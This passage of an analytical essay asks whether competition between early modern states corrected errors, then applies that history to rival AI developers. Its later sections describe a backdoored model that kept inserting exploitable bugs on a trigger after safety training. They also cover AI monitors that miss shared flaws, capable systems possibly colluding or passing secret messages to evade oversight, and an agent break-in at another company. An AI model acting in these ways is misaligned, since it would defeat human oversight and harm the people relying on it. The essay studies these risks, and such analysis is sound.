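Foreign geneticists also tried to correct the error directly. Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had moved from the Soviet Union to the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books in 1946 so that colleagues could judge it for themselves. The president of the 1948 international genetics congress called fighting Lysenkoism one of the field's main tasks.

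But this support may have backfired. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the Cold War made Stalin suspicious of anyone who sided with the Soviet Union's former allies. Lysenko took advantage of this by telling Stalin that Western genetics served racism and eugenics and was useless for farming. Rivalry between states thus helped genetics survive abroad but made it harder for Soviet scientists to defend.

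Stalin also tried to control science in the Eastern Bloc. Its countries were separate states, but they were not free to make their own decisions about biology.

### Errors that rivals copied or prolonged

Rivalry can also spread errors. During most of the Middle Ages, Christian authorities rarely prosecuted anyone for witchcraft. Between about 1520 and 1700, European courts tried at least 80,000 people for it and executed about half. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, argue that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers. Most people believed in witches, so a church could attract followers by showing that it would protect them from the Devil.

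Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries, and used the locations and dates of 424 battles between religious factions to measure competition. Trials were more intense where there was more religious fighting. Germany accounted for 38% of the people tried, while Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland together accounted for only 6%. Sometimes one side explicitly copied the other. In 1628 Protestants in the German town of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because the Catholic authorities in Bamberg and Würzburg were doing so, and he agreed.

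Battles are an imperfect measure of competition, because war could also lead to witch trials by frightening people or weakening the courts. Johnson and Koyama (2014) emphasize the courts in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*. Judges usually had to break the rules on evidence and torture to convict someone of witchcraft. In France, which had more than 2,000 witch trials between 1550 and 1700, trials became less common as the state got better at collecting taxes and enforcing legal procedure. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's tax revenue per person was associated with about half as many trials.

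Johnson and Koyama's explanation is that news of a trial frightened people in the next town, who then demanded trials of their own. A local judge had little reason to consider this, but a central court had to deal with the consequences in both towns. A correlation between taxes and trials cannot prove this explanation, but it suggests that central authority can help stop errors that spread from place to place.

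However, central authority did not reliably produce good judgement. Spain enforced censorship thoroughly, yet the Spanish Inquisition permitted barely two dozen executions for witchcraft. Leeson and Russ think executions were rare because the Catholic Church faced little competition in Spain and could suppress its few rivals.

Rivalry also prolonged errors in trade policy. Under what historians call mercantilism, governments in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries tended to see one country's gain from trade as another's loss. The Dutch Republic had relatively low tariffs and was the richest country in Europe, but England and France tried to take its trade instead of copying its tariffs. England restricted Dutch shipping from 1651, and when France sharply raised its duties on Dutch cloth in 1667, the Dutch retaliated. Britain kept its main shipping restrictions until 1849. The persistence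 of these policies was partly a *correlated failure*, in which several parties make the same mistake because they share assumptions.

The Atlantic slave trade was far worse. Portugal, Spain, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Denmark all took part, and traders shipped more than 12 million Africans across the ocean. The trade was profitable, so competition encouraged other countries to join it. The people it harmed had no say in the governments that allowed it. When British campaigners called for a ban, defenders of the trade replied that France and other rivals would take Britain's share.

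Political division helped in one respect, because Denmark and Britain could ban the slave trade without waiting for other states. But ships from other countries continued to carry slaves after Britain's ban in 1807, and Britain spent decades using treaties, payments and naval patrols to make them stop. Brazil ended its part in the trade only after British warships entered its harbours in 1850 to seize slave ships.

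### Four conditions for correction

Division limited the damage from Catholic censorship and Lysenkoism because four conditions held, at least in part:

- **The harm was local.** *Local harm* falls mainly on whoever made the mistake, so others survive to learn from it. *Shared harm* falls on everyone, whoever made the mistake.
- **The failure was visible.** Other people could tell that the policy had gone wrong, usually by comparing it with what happened elsewhere.
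- **Dissenters could leave.** People who disagreed, or at least their writings, could get beyond the reach of the authority that had made the mistake.
- **Others were free to copy the better practice.** No common authority or pressure from rivals forced them to repeat the mistake.

| Case | Was the harm local? | Was the failure visible? | Could dissenters leave? | Could others do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
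| End of the Ming voyages, if it was an error | Yes | Not for decades | A few merchants, illegally | Yes |
| Catholic censorship | Mostly | Only slowly | Some, and books more easily | Yes, where Rome's control was weak |
| Lysenkoism | Mostly | Yes, to foreign scientists | Rarely after the 1920s | Yes, outside the Soviet bloc |
| Witch trials | No, because fear spread | Rarely, because most people believed in witches | Some, by fleeing | Yes, but under popular pressure |
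| Mercantilist trade barriers | No | Hard to see | Some merchants | Yes, but at a cost if rivals kept theirs |
| Atlantic slave trade | No | Yes, but the traders profited | Not the enslaved | Yes, but rivals could take over the trade |

It matters most that the harm from an error stays local, because if an error ruins everyone, nobody is left to correct it. It also helps if failures are visible, but the people who see a failure may not be able to stop it. Geneticists abroad could see that Lysenko was wrong, but Stalin would not listen to them. Success can also mislead other states, since a government that looked only at slave traders' profits would have thought the slave trade was worth copying.

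These cases are famous rather than representative, so we cannot use them to estimate how often rival states corrected errors. But they suggest that correction is slow even under fairly good conditions. The Soviet ban on genetics lasted 16 years, and Italian science suffered from censorship for generations.

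## What did rivalry between states cost in wars and arms races?

The rival states that sheltered one another's dissenters also fought one another for much of the early modern period. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, gives the average share of time that eleven leading European powers spent at war:

| Half-century | 1550–1600 | 1600–1650 | 1650–1700 | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 | 1800–1850 | 1850–1900 |
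|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at war | 71% | 66% | 54% | 43% | 29% | 36% | 23% |

War was also governments' main expense. The major powers spent 40% to 80% of their budgets directly on their armies and navies. During the Thirty Years' War, France's share reached 95%, counting subsidies to allies and debts from earlier wars. In the eighteenth century, France spent 5% to 10% of its national income on the military, and Britain perhaps as much as 28%. At the end of the Cold War, the United States was spending 5% and the Soviet Union perhaps 10%.

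### The Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was fought over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire, which included modern Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. *The Thirty Years War* (Wilson, 2010) estimates that about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died, and that the Empire lost at least a fifth of its people. That is a far larger share than died in either world war. The population took about 60 years to recover after the war, according to the magazine History Revealed.

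A cautious estimate is that Germany lost a fifth of its population in the Thirty Years' War. Most estimates are between 30% and 40%, according to Gierok (2023), in *The Thirty Years' War and the Decline of Urban Germany*. The higher numbers come from the German historian Günther Franz, who in 1940 estimated losses of about 40% in the countryside and 33% in the towns. Critics replied that many of his sources counted households instead of people, and that towns may have understated their populations to avoid tax. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, still thinks Franz was roughly right, because records of deaths in about 850 communities suggest losses of the same order.

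Few of these people died in battle. Outram finds that combat accounted for no more than about 5% of the population loss, and that plague and hunger killed most of the civilians. Soldiers and refugees spread disease, and armies took the food. The numbers are uncertain, though. One estimate Outram cites puts military deaths from all causes at 600,000, a third of Wilson's figure.

The armies also lived off the towns. The imperial general Albrecht von Wallenstein made communities pay for the troops stationed among them, and took at least 440,000 guilders from Nuremberg alone. Gierok collected financial records from 17 towns and found that the average household's wealth fell by 34%. In 1500 Germany had been about as rich per person as England or the Netherlands, and the printing press had recently spread from its towns to the rest of Europe. By 1700 it was much poorer. Gierok attributes part of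 this decline to the war, though trade was also moving to the Atlantic and guilds were restricting competition.

The war began as a revolt within the Empire, and political division was only one of its causes. But division gave other rulers reasons to join in. Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to keep fighting, then entered the war itself, because both wanted to weaken the Habsburg emperor. Wilson thinks the war was avoidable, and blames its length on the self-interest of everyone involved as well as on issues that were hard to settle.

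### Why rulers kept fighting

If two rulers can both guess who would win a war, they could in principle agree to the likely result without fighting. Hoffman gives two main reasons why early modern rulers so rarely did this. First, they enjoyed the glory and the conquests while their subjects bore most of the burden. Between 1500 and 1790, no major monarch lost his throne because of a defeat in a foreign war. Second, rulers fought over things they could not divide as they could the revenue of a province. Military glory, for example, could be won only by fighting.

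Hoffman's model treats war as a tournament for a prize, *P*. Each of two rulers first decides whether to compete. A ruler who does pays a fixed cost, *b*, to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. He then chooses how many resources, *z*, to commit. Each unit costs him *c*, mainly in political trouble with the people he taxes. If both rulers compete, the first one can expect to gain

*P* × *z*₁ / (*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

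The fraction is his chance of winning, which equals his share of the total resources. If the second ruler has the higher political costs, both go to war when

*P* ≥ *b* × (1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

Together they then commit *P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂) units.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10, and each unit of resources costs either ruler 1. The right-hand side of the condition is 40, so they fight. Each commits 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 from the prize, spends 35, and gains 15 on average. But if each unit costs the second ruler 3, the right-hand side rises to 160. He would expect a net loss from competing, so he stays out, and the first ruler takes the prize unopposed. Rulers are therefore most likely to fight when they are evenly matched.

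The calculation includes only the rulers' own losses from the war. Dead peasants and ruined towns affect it only if they make taxes harder to collect, so a war can be worthwhile for both kings even if it is terrible for their countries.

According to Hoffman, adding more rulers changes little once at least two are willing to fight. His tournament therefore provides evidence mostly about large rewards for winning, and little about whether five rivals are more dangerous than two.

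### How war improved weapons

Early modern armies learned mostly by fighting, keeping what worked and copying the winners when they lost. In Hoffman's model, each unit of military spending is like one draw from a pool of possible improvements, and the next generation of rulers inherits the best one drawn. If the improvements are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of one draw averages 0.5, the best of nine averages 0.9, and the best of 99 averages 0.99. Heavy spending therefore brings large gains while a technology is new and very small ones once it is mature. Gunpowder weapons could still improve a great deal, while mounted archery, which dated from about 800 BC, had almost no room left to improve.

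European weapons did improve quickly. A French infantryman's effective rate of fire in 1750 was at least six times what it had been in 1600. The English navy's firepower, relative to the ships and sailors it used, grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680, while productivity in most large industries grew by 0.1% a year or less. By 1800 Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe.

Frequent war was not enough to produce these improvements. Rulers in eighteenth-century India fought almost constantly and could easily buy modern weapons. But they struggled to raise revenue, and family disputes over the throne made victory less valuable. They spent less and mostly adopted European innovations. China was at war with foreign enemies 56% of the time between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France. But nearly all of those wars involved nomads, and guns were of little use against them until late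 in the period.

During Japan's civil wars, its soldiers learned to fire muskets in volleys about 20 years before Europeans did. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early seventeenth century, the fighting stopped and so did this kind of innovation. Hoffman adds that peace made the population better off.

War therefore helped make Europe inventive, at least in weapons, so we cannot treat its harms as separate from the benefits of division. Some military technology also had civilian uses. John Wilkinson developed a machine for boring cannon, and his methods let him make the accurate cylinders that James Watt's steam engine needed. But Europe's military progress harmed many people who took no part in the rivalry between its states. Hoffman counts colonialism and the slave trade among the consequences of that progress.

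### The risks of unity

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that China, which was unified for long periods, paid less for government than Europe in normal times but was more vulnerable to rare disasters.

In the model, people live along a line, and invaders can attack from one end or both. An army gets weaker the farther it operates from its capital, and a government that leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution. When there is no outside threat, an empire needs no army, while two rival states still spend wastefully on arming against each other. When invaders come, an empire protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution. Rival states already have armies, and together they protect at least as many people and often more.

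The tax records fit the first half of this argument. In 1750 the Chinese government collected about 12 grams of silver per person, while European governments collected an average of 58. That was about 6% of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27% in Europe. In the model, people who pay less tax can afford more children, so an empire's population grows faster in peacetime.

Ko and colleagues find five wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people in China, compared with two in Europe. Between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million. The collapse of the Mongols' own dynasty in the next century may have cut it by up to another quarter. Europe as a whole had only one comparable population collapse after the fall of Rome, caused by the Black Death. A population that grows by 0.3% a year takes about 135 years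 to recover from losing a third of its people.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to unity. China was much closer than Europe to the Eurasian steppe, where the nomads lived. Even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as near to it as Vienna is. Ko and colleagues include this difference in their comparison, so China's larger disasters could be due to stronger enemies as well as a single government. The Mongol conquest is also an awkward example, because China was divided when it began. The Jin dynasty ruled the north and the Song the south, and the Mongols defeated them one after the other.

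Death tolls are unreliable too, because collapsing governments stop counting people. Official records suggest that China's population dropped from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty fell, but a modern estimate puts the remaining population at 23 million.

The main reason to worry about unity, which does not depend on these numbers, is that if one government defends a whole region, its failure can leave everyone exposed at once. Division makes such a failure less likely to spread, but taxpayers must support several armies even when no outsider threatens them.

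### Most of Europe's states disappeared

Rivalry also eliminated most of the competing states. In 1975 the sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, and he thought war was the main reason for the decline. Rulers needed money to fight, so they borrowed, taxed and hired officials to collect the taxes. As cannon, fortresses and permanent armies made war more expensive, small states found it harder to keep up. Stronger neighbours conquered some of them, and others disappeared through marriage, inheritance or negotiated mergers.

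The decline was uneven, and its size depends on what counts as a state. The historical atlas that Ko and colleagues use shows 37 states in Europe in 600, 114 in 1300, and a number that stayed high through the early modern period. It omits many small territories, and the Holy Roman Empire alone may have had as many as 1,000. Much of the consolidation came late. Napoleon's wars and the settlements around them reduced roughly 300 German territories to 39 states by 1815, and most of those joined the new German Empire in 1871.

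Large states did not always survive either. Poland was one of the eleven powers in Hoffman's data, but Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of its territory among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

Europe remained divided even though most of its states did not survive. Coalitions repeatedly formed against rulers who seemed close to dominating the continent, including Louis XIV and Napoleon. Geography probably also helped. In a simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Europe stayed divided even without improvements in military technology.

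Other rivalries ended with one winner, as in Tokugawa Japan and Qin China. The military competition that pushes states to improve also gives the strongest a chance to absorb the rest, which would end the independence that makes a system of competing states useful.

### The naval race before 1914

States also compete in peacetime through *arms races*, in which rivals rapidly increase their military strength in response to one another. Supporters of deterrence think this can prevent war by convincing each side that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Critics think each side sees the other's buildup as a threat, so both become more hostile.

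The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described the process with a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are two countries' levels of arms, the first country's level changes at the rate

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly the first country reacts to its rival, *a* measures how much the expense of arms restrains it, and *g* stands for its grievances. The second country has a similar equation. If both countries have *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, their arms settle at a level of 2 each. But if *k* rises to 1.5 for both, each reacts to the other more strongly than the expense restrains it, and their arms grow without limit. The equations describe the build-up of arms, but they can't be used to predict whether it ends in war.

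The best-known example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. From 1898, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for a large battle fleet. He hoped to make a war so risky for Britain that it would have to give Germany more freedom to act abroad. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and had far more heavy guns than earlier battleships. It made those older ships obsolete, so Britain lost much of its lead. Germany began building similar ships and sped up its programme in 1908. After a public panic in 1909, Britain ordered eight more.

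Britain won the naval race. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army, and in 1914 Britain still had about three modern capital ships for every two of Germany's. Germany's fleet had pushed Britain closer to France and Russia and made British leaders more willing to fight Germany, though it did not cause the Balkan crisis that started the war.

The build-up of armies probably mattered more. Germany, France and Russia all expanded their armies in 1913 and 1914, and some German leaders thought it would be better to fight soon than to wait until Russia had finished. An arms race can therefore encourage war when one side expects to fall behind.

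### Do arms races usually lead to war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers to see whether those preceded by an arms race were more likely to end in war. For each pair of countries, he estimated how fast each country's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. He counted a high result as an arms race. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and in only 3 of the other 71.

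These results looked stronger than they were. Wallace multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one country's spending grows by 20% and the other's by 5%, the product is 100, the same as if both had grown by 10%. Wallace also split the world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries, so one large war could count as many confirmations.

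Diehl (1983) tried to replicate the finding and got a much weaker result. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race (23%) and 9 of 73 without one (12%). With so few wars, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) combined the competing measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. In one test, using Diehl's measure on 257 disputes, war followed 26% of the disputes with an arms race and 8% of those without. The link between arms races and war held for each measure and each list. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

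All of these studies began with countries already in a dispute, so their data would have left out any arms race that deterred a dispute altogether. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by identifying arms races between long-term rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. In a more recent count of confrontations between rivals, based on a provisional measure of arms races, 21% of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 8% of the rest.

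It is still unclear how much of the danger comes from the arms themselves. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Countries that expect a war have good reason to arm, so the same hostility could cause both the race and the war. The figures are best read as evidence that arms races are a warning sign. Most disputes that followed an arms race still ended without war, but none of these studies found that arms races made war less likely.

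### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union is the strongest case for deterrence. By the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, and they never fought a direct, full-scale war.

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament can lead to war, because a larger arsenal can remove the temptation to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95% of the other side's missiles. If the victim had 100 missiles, it would have 5 left, and a reckless government might take the risk of attacking. If the victim had 2,000, it would have 100 left, enough to devastate the attacker. But *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their model, finds that its results rest on questionable assumptions about when governments would attack and what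 a nuclear war would be like.

Deterrence also does little to prevent a war that starts by accident, and there were several close calls:

- **January 1961:** An American B-52 bomber broke apart over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs aboard. One of them went through most of its arming steps, and a single switch helped prevent it from exploding.
- **October 1962:** During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to use it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
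- **November 1979:** Data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with radar stations and satellites, which showed no missiles.
- **September 1983:** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The system had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

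We do not know how close any of these events came to causing a war, since other people might still have prevented one. In several of them, safeguards worked. But rivalry made the mistakes more dangerous, because each side kept weapons ready to launch and had little time to check a warning.

The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949 and broke up in 1991. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% in each of those 42 years, the world would still have had about a 43% chance of avoiding it for the whole period. The same record could therefore have come from a safe system or from one that was quite likely to fail.

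Nuclear weapons also changed who would be harmed if rivalry led to war. During the Thirty Years' War, much of Europe lay outside the worst fighting, and the Dutch economy prospered. After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could have ruined harvests around the world, including in neutral countries that had no say in the arms race.

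## Does the record of rival states apply to AI developers?

Rival European states could correct some mistakes because the harm stayed local, outsiders could see the failure, dissenters could leave and other governments were free to do better. They also had time, sometimes generations. AI developers meet these five conditions for some failures but not for others:

| Failure | Is the harm local? | Is it visible? | Can people leave? | Can others do better? | Is there time to learn? |
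|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI product | Mostly | Usually | Yes, by switching products | Yes | Yes |
| Bad national AI policy | Mostly | Slowly | Some people and companies | Yes | Usually |
| Seizure of power in one country | At first | Perhaps too late | Often not | Yes, abroad | Only if the regime doesn't spread |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Yes, once people fall ill | No | Yes, but one careless developer is enough | Very little |
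| Loss of control over a highly capable AI | No | Perhaps not | No | Only beforehand | Perhaps none |

If a company sells a model that invents court cases, lawyers who rely on it get into trouble and the company loses customers. Its rivals stay in business and learn what to test for. But a virus that someone designed with one company's model would also infect people who had never used AI. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face falls between these two cases. It harmed another company, but everyone survived and could learn from it, which might not be true of a failure by a much more capable system.

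Customers notice many product faults, but some flaws are hard to see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. It also cites an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs in response to a particular trigger, and the model kept doing so after safety training. A rival company that tested such a model without knowing the trigger might find nothing wrong.

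Customers can easily switch models and researchers can change employers, but they are still exposed to whatever a reckless AI company builds after they leave it. Galileo's publishers in Leiden, by contrast, were largely beyond Rome's reach. Leaving can also intensify a race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for first place.

Developers can copy one another more easily than early modern states could, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can study a model that is on sale. Whether they copy a safer practice depends partly on how far it would set them back in the race. Dangerous abilities spread in the same ways, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

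Of the five, time is what AI developers have least of. Rival states had decades to learn from one another, but if a flaw in an AI model goes unnoticed for six months, several newer models may already have it.

Supporters of multipolar development still see an advantage in repeated attempts. If several systems of similar ability appear one after another, developers can learn from the flaws of each before building the next. A project whose first system took over the world would get only one attempt. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed methods for controlling models that nobody had yet seen, and developers did learn to manage chatbots largely by trial and error, but people can learn this way only from failures they survive.

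### Five developers or one

Suppose five independent developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If racing doubles each developer's chance to 4%, the total is 18.5%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A single project is safer only if its own chance of disaster is below those totals. Suppose its chance is 12%, because nobody outside it can spot its mistakes. That is three times the chance for any one of the five racing developers, but still lower than the total for all five. If the five were not racing, their total would be below 12%, and the world would be safer with them.

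Rivals may also prevent some of one another's disasters, for example by finding a flaw in time. If this halved each racing developer's chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would fall back to 9.6%. For the five together to be as safe as a single project with a 2% chance, each would need a chance of about 0.4%, so rivals would have to prevent nine in ten of the disasters that racing developers would otherwise cause. That seems unlikely, given how slowly rival states corrected one another.

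Five developers will probably release more faulty products than one, but this is much less worrying when the harms are local, because the other developers learn something from each failure and customers can switch to a competitor.

### Do AI companies make the same mistakes?

The calculation assumes that the developers fail independently. At the other extreme, suppose all five use the same methods and either all make the same fatal mistake or all avoid it. The total chance of disaster is then 2%, however many developers there are. Extra developers add no risk, but they do not correct the others' mistakes either, because they all overlook the same things.

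Ghanem describes how correlated failure weakens checking. Let *b* be the chance that one AI system introduces a flaw into a given task, and *t* the chance that another system fails to notice it. If E stands for the average over all tasks, the share of tasks that end with an unnoticed flaw is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both systems tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose neither system ever fails on the easier half of the tasks, but on the harder half the builder introduces a flaw 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of flaws. Averaged over all tasks, their failure rates are 10% and 20%. If their failures were independent, 2% of tasks would end with an unnoticed flaw, but the actual figure is 4%.

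Engineering standards usually treat a checker as independent if it has different staff, managers and funding from the builder. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet that standard and still train their models on much the same public text.

Several studies find that models from different companies make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points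 on one leaderboard and seven on the other, after controlling for accuracy and other features.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about real events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other questions and an unexpected event will make any set of forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, the three companies' models were far from independent forecasters.

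The most informative test involved whole computer programs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an initial screening. On a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent.

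Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

Having several programs still helped a lot. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio only 419. But the 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 to 419, because voting removed mistakes that only one program made and almost none of those that several shared.

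Different companies' models are not always alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models deviated in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. These were the two best performers, an exception to the trend for better models to err more alike. In Spiro's forecasting test, other versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Two developers' models may therefore be nearly independent on one kind of task and quite similar on another.

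Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They measured how much 38 models' writings had in common using a compression program, which exploits repeated patterns, and then removed the effect of which characters each model used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086, still above chance, for the pairs that wrote least alike. How similar the models' answers were in meaning made almost no difference.

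These are all test questions or small programs, so they do not show how likely two companies are to share a catastrophic flaw, such as a training method that makes models hide their aims. But they do suggest that five companies provide fewer than five independent checks.

### Could AI systems watch one another?

Some people hope that if one company's AI system tried to escape control, other companies' independently designed systems could detect it and help stop it, much as a law-abiding majority restrains criminals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion gets harder as systems differ more in their knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some work as auditors or compete with the others. It also proposes relying on systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own.

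The best-known objection is that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate with one another against people. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares using AIs to check one another to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. According to the page, separately trained models can already send each other secret messages. A monitor clever enough to catch every trick might also be clever enough to betray its owners. Even if it did report a cheating system, the developers would still have to know how to fix it.

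European history partly supports this objection. The balance of power helped the larger European states stay independent of one another, but it did not protect the peoples of Africa, Asia and the Americas whom those states conquered. If AI systems became much more powerful than people, rivalry between the systems might protect people no better.

On the other hand, AI systems with different goals would also be dangerous to one another. One of them might do better by siding with people than by helping a stronger system and trusting it to share power. No one has shown that collusion is inevitable, or how to rule it out among systems much more capable than today's.

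AI models can misjudge one another's work without colluding. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama as 67% correct, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Like Kim's team, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

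Better checking therefore depends on how different the systems are, which the number of companies is a poor guide to. A single project could build several systems on different principles, while five companies could train theirs in almost the same way. Ghanem suggests measuring independence directly, by testing whether a checker misses the builder's own flaws more often than flaws planted by someone else. He also recommends conventional testing software and mathematical proofs, which, for the faults they cover, do not share a language model's blind spots.

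Even honest and independent monitors help only if they can act in time. Defenders can often shut out a system that they catch breaking into a network, but they cannot recall a virus that has begun to spread, even if they discover who designed it.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Several developers can also cause a disaster even if none of them is careless. Suppose five companies each have a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and each honestly considers whether publishing its model's weights would do more good than harm. Four decide it would not, but the fifth is more optimistic and publishes, so the others' caution achieves little.

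Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and *N* of them decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In their main example, the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. All of them want what is best and none is biased, but the group goes wrong because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken.

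In 1859, for instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner to do it. Thomas Austin reportedly said that a few "could do little harm", but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Columbus benefited from the same arithmetic. Having many independent decision-makers can be worth the risk when the harm from a bad attempt is local, but it may be far too dangerous when everyone shares that harm.

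The curse is weaker when the companies' judgements are correlated. If all five relied on the same evidence and made the same errors, the chance of one publishing would stay close to 16%. But a vote among them would be less useful, because they would tend to be wrong together.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people concerned share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or each demand stronger grounds before acting alone. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should take any step whose estimated value is above zero, but when there are four, each should act only if the estimate is above 1, a full standard deviation higher. They can also defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at a conference the next year. National laws solve only part of the problem, though,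 because the most optimistic country can still permit what the others forbid. The curse can also work in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it.

One objection to this caution is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their advice in the past might not have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures. They add that scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential to authority, so a push towards acting alone may have done good then that it would not do now.

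### Failures that history cannot record

The tendency to remember successes more easily than failures is a mild form of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. The bias is total for disasters that kill everyone, because no survivors remain to record them. If 100 civilisations each had an even chance of destroying themselves within a thousand years, about 50 would survive. Their historians would find no fatal failure in the record, just as they would if the chance had been one in a million.

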